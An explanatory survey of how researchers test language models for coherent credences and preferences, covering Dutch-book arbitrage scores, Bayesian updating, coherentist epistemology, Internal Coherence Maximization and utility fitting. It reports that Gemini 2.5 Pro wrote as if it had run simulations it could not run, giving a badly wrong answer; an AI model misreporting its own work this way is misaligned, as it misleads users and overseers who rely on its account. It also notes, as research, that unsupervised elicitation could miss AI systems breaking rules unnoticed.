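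In a second comparison, every set had eight events: the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of A with B. In the linked sets, the four combinations covered every way in which A could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the combinations belonged to different ranges, so no such sum applied. Mean profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets, and the difference was 0.0021 in a similar test across two days. The model's probabilities for combinations are evidently inconsistent with its probabilities for their parts. But any forecaster with small, unrelated errors would show the same pattern, because the linked sets add an equation that those errors can violate.

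### The same events in a different prompt

GPT-OSS-120B's coherence changed with the prompt even when the events stayed the same. When the prompt included the share of past returns in each range, the arbitrage profit fell. When the model instead had to count those shares itself, use them as starting estimates and then apply its judgment, the profit rose a lot. The true shares would have been perfectly coherent forecasts, so the model must have miscounted them or adjusted them differently from one question to the next. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot.

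Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit by a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven notes from the user, and most made the answers significantly less coherent, including one that mentioned having had coffee that morning. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. An anchor like 70% can easily break coherence if it affects every answer. Suppose the model would have given an event 40% and its opposite 60%, but the note moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. The answers become 43% and 61%, which add up to 104% and give a profit of 0.02, about ten times the model's usual average.

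Randomness explains little of this model's incoherence, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs, and averaging the runs helped only modestly. But asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar contrast on questions about politics, business and war. It tested three models on 30 scenarios for violations of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, a narrower event should not get a higher probability than a broader one, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. When the questions were asked in separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they were asked in one dialogue, the violation rate fell to 10% for Gemini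 2.5 Pro, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, had a violation in only one scenario.

In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The arbitrage profits from these two violations are 0.115 and 0.10. Filbry and colleagues count only whether a violation occurs, reasoning that a bettor can scale up any Dutch book by raising the stakes. A gap of one percentage point therefore counts the same as a gap of 23 in their violation rates, which don't show how serious the typical violation was.

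They conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a persistent representation shared between conversations. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish this way, because a model that has just output 35% can answer the opposite question coherently by subtracting from 100, without using any stable estimate.

### Changing credences when evidence arrives

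De Finetti's theorem concerns credences held at one time. Bayes' rule covers how they should change with evidence. The new credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. If two explanations start at 50% each, and a test gives a result that was 80% likely under the first and 20% likely under the second, credence in the first should rise to 80%.

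Filbry and colleagues tested whether models follow the rule over a series of observations. In a version of Twenty Questions, the models had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. The correct update depended on the model's own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal, so the test measured whether the model combined those estimates consistently. In the other environment, ProteinWorld, the models classified invented proteins from the results of invented experiments. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, so there was a single right answer.

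Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models departed from Bayes' rule after a few observations. By the end, they put over 30 percentage points less probability on the correct answer than the ideal Bayesian agent, which also chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning removed almost all the error in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, where Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent. In Twenty Questions, the same model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers.

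A harder version of ProteinWorld required calculations that have no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified simulation as the necessary method, but it could not run code. In one case it wrote as if it had simulated the experiments, and gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1%. Its probabilities for the four candidates added up to 100%, so this wrong answer was coherent. With a programming tool, the model ran a real simulation and gave that protein 26.6%.

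### Two other ways to score a violation

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, a 2024 paper by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, takes a different approach to limiting the bettor's profit. Instead of capping the stakes, Paleka and colleagues let the prices move as the bettor trades. Someone who moves the price of a ticket from p to r earns log r − log p if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a statement and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. A bettor who moves both prices to 0.555 makes about 0.095 whether the statement is true or false. For credences p in a statement and q in its denial, the guaranteed profit is:

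−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

Their second measure, the frequentist metric, allows for noise. A forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens will get estimates that vary from one set of simulations to the next, and vary most for events with probabilities near 50%. The metric therefore divides the size of a mismatch by the expected variation. For a statement given probability p and its denial given probability q, it is |p + q − 1| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)), with a tiny constant added under the root to avoid division by zero.

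| Credences in a statement and its denial | Profit with capped stakes | Profit with moving prices | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.14 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.30 |

The last two rows both miss 100% by ten points, so the measure with capped stakes scores them the same. The other two measures penalise the last row more heavily. In that row, one answer implies an 11% chance that the statement is false and the other implies a 1% chance. An insurer would care much more about that difference than about the difference between 50% and 40%. The measure with moving prices also penalises small gaps the least, since making a gap ten times smaller divides the penalty by about 100.

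Paleka and colleagues count a violation when a score is at least as bad as the score for the pair 0.50 and 0.60. Each of their ten checks applies to a group of two to four related questions. On questions from forecasting websites, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks by the measure with moving prices. It failed 27% of the checks that an event is no more probable than something it implies. Unlike the linear program of Andrews and Sarkar, these checks don't cover everything that coherence requires of a set of answers, but they are easy to apply to ordinary news questions.

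### Coherent forecasts and correct ones

Some of Paleka and colleagues' checks tracked accuracy much better than others. One required the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. Models that did better on this check tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, which requires the probabilities of A and not-A to add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Always answering 50% passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 50% times 50% is 25%, not 50%, which may partly explain the difference.

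General ability could explain some of the correlation, since better models may be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found that the models' Brier scores correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly with Brier scores on both sets, but they tested few models.

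Making a set of forecasts coherent improves its accuracy in one limited sense. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones, by ordinary geometric distance, lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the rain example, 70% and 50% become 60% and 40%. The total squared error then falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it stays dry. The guaranteed gain is the squared distance moved, so it is tiny for a model that is already nearly coherent, and it applies to the total, not to each forecast.

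In practice, reconciling a model's answers may not make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini a question and several related ones, adjusted the answers to make them more consistent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. The adjustment made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. Some inconsistency could remain even on the checks used. If a model gives 0.5 to a statement, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, reconciling neighbouring answers gives about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which still differ by about 0.1.

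A model can also be perfectly coherent but have no accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar mention a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's credences are all 0 or 1 and fit a single outcome, so no Dutch book exists. Dragonevskiy found signs of a milder version of this problem in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its median arbitrage profit was 0.0001 on questions in a fixed format, but the model was also almost completely certain of most answers, including answers about invented things. One couldn't tell from the low score alone whether the model had good judgment or was indiscriminately confident.

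The same model was much less coherent across formats. When Dragonevskiy posed each statement as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English, the mean guaranteed profit was 0.064, and 13% of statements gave more than 0.25. The median profit was zero on pairs of questions about capitals and ages, but between 0.43 and 0.48 on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths. A pair of bets can yield at most 0.5, so the model was giving nearly opposite answers to these comparisons with great confidence.

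### What the number describes

Arbitrage profit describes a model's responses, which may not reveal anything that deserves to be called belief. Even an ordinary fault in the test can make the responses misleading. Dragonevskiy read each credence from the probabilities of the first token in the answer. In the first run, one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", so some answers came out reversed. This looked like severe incoherence in the model, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

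A tester also has to decide which responses belong to the same agent. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because it isn't clear that credences should agree across roles. Within a role, different descriptions of the same event should get the same credence. A user's optimism about a stock is an intermediate case, because it might be weak evidence that the stock will rise. But the probabilities of a rise and of no rise should still add up to 100%, as long as both questions include the user's optimistic comment.

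Adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions. A low score on a small or loosely connected set may mean only that the answers had few chances to contradict each other. The stock test partly avoids this problem by asking about every event that the four ranges allow. It can also cover events whose outcomes are not yet known, when accuracy cannot be scored. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the figure for the next day.

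### How much coherence anyone can check

The linear program needs an entry for every possible combination of outcomes. Four ranges on each of four days give only 256 combinations, which it handles easily. Statements that can each be true or false independently are harder, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Ten statements have 1,024, and 30 have over a billion.

Probabilistic satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some distribution fits a given set of probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is the same as deciding whether credences are coherent. *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) credits Georgakopoulos and colleagues with proving in the 1980s that the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but a fast method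 that always found one could also be used to solve a large family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a short version of the argument. If a set of credences is coherent, some distribution over a small number of outcomes fits them, and anyone who has that distribution can confirm the fit by addition. The problem is hard because, when every credence is 1, the credences are coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Testing whether a large set of statements is logically consistent is therefore already as hard as testing probabilities. This result concerns the worst case, and software can still solve many particular cases.

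A tester can keep the work manageable by limiting the size of the groups. Dragonevskiy defines a ladder of bettors, in which a bettor at level k may use at most k statements at a time, connected by a known rule of inference. At level 2, the bettor can compare a statement with its denial or its paraphrase. Level 3 adds rules such as transitivity (if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C). The largest profit at level k equals the largest distance from coherence in any permitted group, and it never falls as k rises. For any fixed k, the amount of checking grows manageably with the number of statements. A thousand statements contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and each group needs only a small linear program. The ten checks of Paleka and colleagues cover the lower levels of this ladder.

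Dragonevskiy proposes to define how well a model understands a set of words by the highest level of the ladder it reaches before a bettor can make more than some small profit, and has also trained models against such bettors. This definition would need some other way to exclude indiscriminate certainty. It is more persuasive as a description of what a tester can establish, because passing one level doesn't guarantee passing the next. Suppose eleven candidates apply for one job and a model gives each of them a 10% chance. Any ten of these credences add up to 100%, so a bettor who can use only ten at a time can't guarantee a profit. All eleven add up to 110%, so a bettor who sells the model an eleventh of a ticket on each candidate makes a guaranteed profit of about 0.009.

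## Beliefs that support each other

Beliefs about unrelated subjects can obey every rule of probability and still give no reason to believe one another. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, want coherence to justify beliefs, so they also require the beliefs to support one another. On a coherence theory, this mutual support justifies the beliefs, and none of them has to be justified on its own.

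The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, 2025) describes several attempts to define support. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required that each belief follow logically from the others taken together, a condition that almost no everyday set of beliefs meets. Suppose John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun the robber used, and deposited a large sum the next day. None of these facts follows from the other two, though they plainly belong together. C. I. Lewis required only that each belief be more probable given the others.

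Laurence BonJour proposed a richer account in 1985, in which a system of beliefs must be logically consistent and becomes more coherent as it contains fewer probabilistic conflicts, more and stronger inferential connections, fewer subsystems unconnected to the rest, and fewer unexplained anomalies. BonJour gave no rule for combining these criteria, so the account often doesn't determine which of two systems is more coherent overall. Counting connections also favours large systems, because they contain more beliefs to connect.

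An old objection to any such account is that for every coherent system there may be another that is just as coherent but contradicts it, as two well-plotted novels about the same murder might contradict each other. Most coherence theorists therefore give a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as beliefs about what one seems to see.

### Two measures that disagree

Later philosophers turned Lewis's idea into formulas. Shogenji proposed one in 1999, and Glass and Olsson each proposed the other, the overlap measure, in 2002:

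Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

overlap measure = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Shogenji's measure is 1 when the claims are independent, above 1 when they make each other more probable, and below 1 when they make each other less probable. The overlap measure ranges from 0, when the claims cannot both be true, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime, and two witnesses each make a claim about who it was.

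| The two claims | P of each | P of both | P of at least one | Shogenji | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was 1 or 2" and "It was 2 or 3" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| "It was neither 1 nor 2" and "It was neither 2 nor 3" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

Shogenji's measure ranks the first pair as more coherent, because learning that one claim is true raises the probability of the other from 20% to 50%. In the second pair, the probability rises only from 80% to 87.5%. The overlap measure ranks the second pair higher, because both claims are true in seven of the nine cases where at least one is, compared with one in three for the first pair.

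Each measure goes wrong when someone is nearly certain of everything. Two unrelated claims with probabilities of 99% get an overlap of 0.98, although they don't support each other. Shogenji's measure correctly gives them 1, but it can't give more than 1.01 to any pair of claims at 99%, even if each entails the other. To get a useful score, a tester would need probabilities from before the evidence for the claims was available, and it isn't obvious what those are for a language model that learned the claims and the evidence together.

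Adding a claim can also raise one measure while lowering another. In the encyclopedia's example, one source says that a creature called Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims seem odd together until a third source adds that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that, among the animals someone might be discussing, 10% are birds, 90% cannot fly, 1% are flightless birds and 0.5% are penguins. The third claim raises Shogenji's measure, extended to three claims, from 0.11 to 11. It lowers the overlap from 0.010 to 0.005, and an extra claim can never raise this form of the overlap measure.

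Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far claims agree, while Shogenji's ratio measures how striking the agreement is. Philosophers have proposed many other measures and haven't settled on one, so a developer who asks for "mutual support" hasn't yet specified a target.

### Why more coherence can mean less truth

Agreement between witnesses supports what they say only if their individual reports have some credibility. Suppose several people name suspect 2 without influencing one another. If they pick names at random, the probability that suspect 2 is guilty stays at 10% however many of them agree. If each names the culprit 28% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, one report raises the probability to 28%, two raise it to 58% and three to 83%. BonJour had claimed that agreement could justify a belief even if no single report had any credibility. Huemer and then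 Olsson proved this false on the standard definitions of independence and credibility. Coherence can only amplify credibility that the reports already have, and it does so much less when they are not independent. Answers from one language model are seldom independent, since the same parameters produce all of them.

Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) proved that a more coherent set of claims is not always more likely to be true as a whole, even when the witnesses reporting the claims have some credibility. This holds for any measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims, although Olsson's version exempts measures that give every case of two identical reports the same score. The theorems assume favourable conditions, namely that the reports are independent given the facts, that each report raises the probability of the claim reported, and that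 the witnesses are equally reliable in the two situations being compared.

An example with the ten suspects shows how this can happen. In one case, three witnesses say "1, 2 or 3", "1 or 2" and "1 or 3". In another, they say "1, 2, 3 or 4", "1, 5, 6 or 7" and "1, 8, 9 or 10". Either way, all three claims are true only if suspect 1 did it. Both measures rate the first trio as more coherent, Shogenji's by 8.3 to 1.6 and overlap by 0.33 to 0.10. Let x be the probability that a witness makes a claim when it is false, divided by the probability when it is true. After the reports, the probability that all three claims are true is:

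first trio: 1 / (1 + 2x + 7x³)

second trio: 1 / (1 + 9x²)

With poor witnesses (x = 0.5), the first trio is more likely to be true, at 35% against 31% for the second. With good witnesses (x = 0.1), the second trio is more likely to be true, at 92% against 83%. The order reverses because only one witness in the first trio has to be wrong if suspect 2 or 3 is guilty. In the second trio, at least two witnesses must be wrong unless suspect 1 is guilty, and good witnesses rarely make two mistakes. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses a pair of trios whose order reverses in this way. Whichever trio a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability.

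Olsson's proof instead uses two witnesses who say the same thing, and varies how probable their claim was initially. This proof doesn't apply to the overlap measure, because that measure gives any two identical claims a score of 1, but the trios above are still counterexamples to it.

The main reply is that coherence can be good evidence of truth without guaranteeing it. In Angere's computer simulations, the more probable set scored higher in most cases on nearly all the established measures. Other philosophers want the theorems to hold more things equal between the two sets, but according to the encyclopedia, enough such conditions would make coherence indicate truth by definition. For an engineer, a tendency that holds in most cases is a decent reason to recheck answers that fit badly with the rest. It is a weaker reason to search for the highest-scoring answers, because the search may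 pick one of the exceptions.

### Coherence graphs

The philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence doesn't need probabilities at all. Each proposition is a point in a graph. A positive link joins two propositions that fit together, for example because one explains the other, and a negative link joins two that conflict. The task is to divide the propositions into accepted and rejected so as to satisfy as many links as possible. A positive link wants both propositions on the same side, and a negative link wants them on opposite sides. If A(u,v) is the weight of the link between u and v, the coherence of accepting the set U is, up to a constant:

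coherence(U) = −Σ A(u,v), with the sum running over every u in U and every v outside it

Suppose one claim says that a clinic opens on Saturdays, a second that it offers Saturday appointments, and a third that it is closed all weekend. The first two have a link of +1, and each has a link of −1 to the third. Accepting the first two and rejecting the third gives a coherence of 2, the maximum. Accepting only the third also gives 2, because swapping the accepted and rejected claims doesn't change the score. Thagard breaks such ties by giving reports of observations some acceptability of their own, so a photograph of the clinic's opening hours could break this one. Finding the most coherent division into accepted and rejected claims is a version of MAX-CUT, a standard hard problem in computer science, though software can solve small cases exactly.

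Researchers have nearly always drawn these graphs by hand. In *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested whether language models could construct them. They generated 76 graphs of 5 to 23 propositions, wrote sentences to match, such as "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", and asked models to recover the links from the sentences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 0.90 on graphs with few links and 0.69 on graphs with many. GPT-4o averaged about 0.77 and 0.47, respectively, when the sentences stated every property with certainty.

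All of these models are now old, and the benchmark tests for something weaker than mutual support. It counts "The living room is hot" and "the living room is bright" as a positive link because they concern the same room and don't conflict, although neither is much of a reason to believe the other. The test also puts all the propositions in one prompt, so it measures whether a model can spot relations between someone else's claims. A developer could collect a model's own answers from separate conversations and use that skill to check them.

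### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a training method on mutual support. Developers usually teach a model a task by giving it examples that people have labelled, which fails when the task is too hard for people to judge. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead has a pretrained model label the examples itself, looking for labels that predict one another and don't conflict. The developers then train the model on the result. The score for a set of labels is:

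score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first term is high when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest. Suppose the model must label "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Calling both true expresses one recognisable idea of harmlessness, so each label makes the other more predictable. The second term is needed because the labels would also be highly predictable if every example had the same one. Wen and colleagues used only simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct, and that two replies can't each be better than the other.

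The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction by choosing the consistent combination with the best score. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some of these changes early on lets the search escape from a poor set of labels. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, and it needs two to four steps per example on average.

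The separate repair step matters because the score penalizes contradictions only lightly. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and the formula counts each conflicting pair twice, once in each order. One contradiction therefore lowers the score about as much as a drop from 90% to 86% in the probability of a single label.

They compared Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with the same models trained on other labels:

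| Task | Other labels | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | Correct ones | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | Correct ones | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | One person's judgment per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | Correct ones | 80.5% | 79.7% |

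On the last task, five human annotators reached only about 60%. The test answers for helpful replies came from a majority vote of four people, so that result shows only that ICM predicted what several people would say better than training on one person's opinions did. A probe trained only on a consistency condition scored between 53% and 67% on the first three tasks, much worse than ICM.

Removing the contradiction term made the results on common misconceptions only moderately worse. When the model compared replies, however, the search without this term almost always gave every example the same label. The predictability term apparently accounts for most of the performance, while the logical rules exclude this degenerate solution.

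Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the model judge 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a scoring model on those judgments, and rewarded the assistant for replies that scored well. On another Anthropic scoring model, the assistant scored about the same on average as one trained with high-quality human labels. It was better at chat and safety but worse at maths and code.

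ICM can only find concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning those it readily uses to make sense of the examples. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The instructions only asked which poem was better, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing. No method could have discovered this preference without being told about it, so the test shows an unavoidable limit of ICM and doesn't measure how well it performs on a well-specified task.

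### What makes the labels true

Labels that predict one another could all be wrong. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that methods like ICM can still improve accuracy because the pretrained model has already learned a lot about the world. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under that model. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Answers that follow a familiar pattern have a higher joint probability.

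They prove that this kind of coherence limits how misleading a sample can be. If a set of answers has coherence χ, measured in bits, and someone checks it against N randomly chosen questions with known answers, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on the sample differs from the overall accuracy by at most:

√( (−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N )

The limit is 32 percentage points for a coherence of −100 bits, 1,000 known answers and 95% confidence. So the guarantee is loose, and it requires known answers, which ICM does not use. It also depends on the pretrained model, because the true answers will have low coherence if the model assigns them low probability.

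Unlike joint probability, ICM's score depends on how well each label can be predicted from all the others, so labels can support one another circularly. A variation on an example from Qiu and colleagues illustrates the old objection about rival coherent systems. Suppose one person in 100 puts mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 99 people put either mustard or another sauce on burgers and either ketchup or another sauce on chips, and they divide evenly among the four combinations. Either mayonnaise answer predicts the other with certainty, so that pair gets a perfect score for predictability. Each of the other combinations is about 25 times as probable but scores worse, because one answer predicts the other only half the time.

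In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in more realistic tasks. They replaced ICM with a procedure that needs much less compute, in which a model labels some examples and then uses those labels as a guide for the next round. Earlier work had found this procedure's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several kinds of probe.

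In one experiment, the models had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two options, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two, presumably because these features were less salient to the models than someone's opinion. ICM's score might not prevent the failure caused by the character's opinion, because labels that always followed that opinion would predict one another well and would never mark both solutions as correct.

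Stating the intended concept in the prompt did not reliably help. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from the procedure that used less compute matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. That procedure did better on comments from news sites, where it was the only method asked about sexual explicitness that didn't largely label by toxicity instead. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, every method that used no labels for the task was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

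Developers are most likely to need a method like this when they can't check its labels. Wen and colleagues could see that ICM had failed on the poems because they knew which ones mentioned the sun. Canavan and colleagues warn that if a company used such a method to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, a failure could stay hidden until it did serious harm.

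## Coherent preferences

People with the same beliefs may still choose differently because they want different things. Language models now help people with hiring, healthcare and money, so researchers have begun to test whether the models' choices are consistent with one another.

### What the axioms require

The standard account comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in the 1940s when a single scale of value can explain someone's choices between lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to different outcomes with known probabilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, test language models on the theory's four conditions, or axioms:

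- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta also prefers soup to pasta.
- Independence: an agent that prefers soup to salad also prefers a coin toss between soup and pasta to a coin toss between salad and pasta.
- Continuity: if salad ranks between soup and pasta, some lottery between soup and pasta is exactly as good as salad.

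If all four hold, a utility function can assign each outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose a diner gives soup a utility of 1 and pasta 0, and finds salad as good as a 60% chance of soup and a 40% chance of pasta. Salad then has a utility of 0.6, so she will choose it over a coin toss between soup and pasta, which averages 0.5. The 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale. The theorem does not restrict which outcomes the agent prefers.

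A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup violates transitivity. If she holds a voucher for pasta, she will pay 10 cents to exchange it for salad, then 10 more for soup, and 10 more for pasta again. She now has the voucher she started with and 30 cents less, and a trader can repeat the process until she runs out of money. This series of trades is called a money pump, and it exploits incoherent preferences in the way a Dutch book exploits incoherent credences.

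### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually ran each prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

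They then fitted a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x about 84% of the time. Under the formula, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average more than half the time, so no choice of averages can reproduce a cycle like the diner's. The formula will therefore be a poor fit for a model with many such cycles.

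The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose by coin toss. The larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

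The cycle measure depends on how decisive a model is as well as how well ordered its preferences are. Suppose a model chooses x over y 70% of the time, y over z 70% of the time, and x over z 80% of the time. Its majority choices form a perfect ranking, but drawing one answer for each pair produces a cycle 17% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also use average confidence as a proxy for completeness, although someone who is indifferent between tea and coffee has complete preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" to mean the probability that a model answers with one of the options offered.

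### Answer order and indifference

Even leading models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome had that label. GPT-4o did so when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into a 50% preference, and it made the fitted utilities more accurate on new pairs. The car example supports their explanation, but the better accuracy is weak evidence for it, since averaging would remove a bias towards one letter whatever its cause.

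The researchers also changed the language, spelling, wording and option labels, and put the questions after long stretches of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But every variation kept the forced choice, which turned out to matter a great deal.

One of the best-known findings in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice helped create the ranking. *Utility Engineering* had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a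 model may deny such a preference when asked outright even though its choices imply one. Both results could be right if GPT-4o has a slight preference that it follows only when it can't answer neutrally. Such a preference could still matter in a task that requires a choice, but it is poor evidence that the model would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Neutral answers are common in newer tests too. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values such as privacy and truthfulness, and the models did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons. It then compared each model's ranking of 16 values with its choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, leaving neutral answers out of the ranking raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the dilemmas forced a choice. When models could also stay neutral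 in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

"Depends" may also express incomplete preferences rather than indifference. Someone who is indifferent between a car and $3,000 should prefer $3,001 to the car. Someone with incomplete preferences has no settled way to compare the two, so the extra dollar may make no difference. Mazeika and colleagues changed the sum by thousands of dollars, which is too much to distinguish the two cases.

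### Better versions of the same outcome

Random triples may also be an easy test of transitivity, since outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact are easy for most people to rank. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested closely related outcomes instead. They had a model write three weaker and three stronger versions of outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. After quality checks, they had 100 of these seven-step ladders, and they compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version of an outcome at least as often as a worse one.

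Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model can thus prefer the improved outcome to the original, the original to some third statement, and the third statement to the improved outcome, which is a cycle that a trader could exploit.

| Model | Curves that never fell, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
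|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

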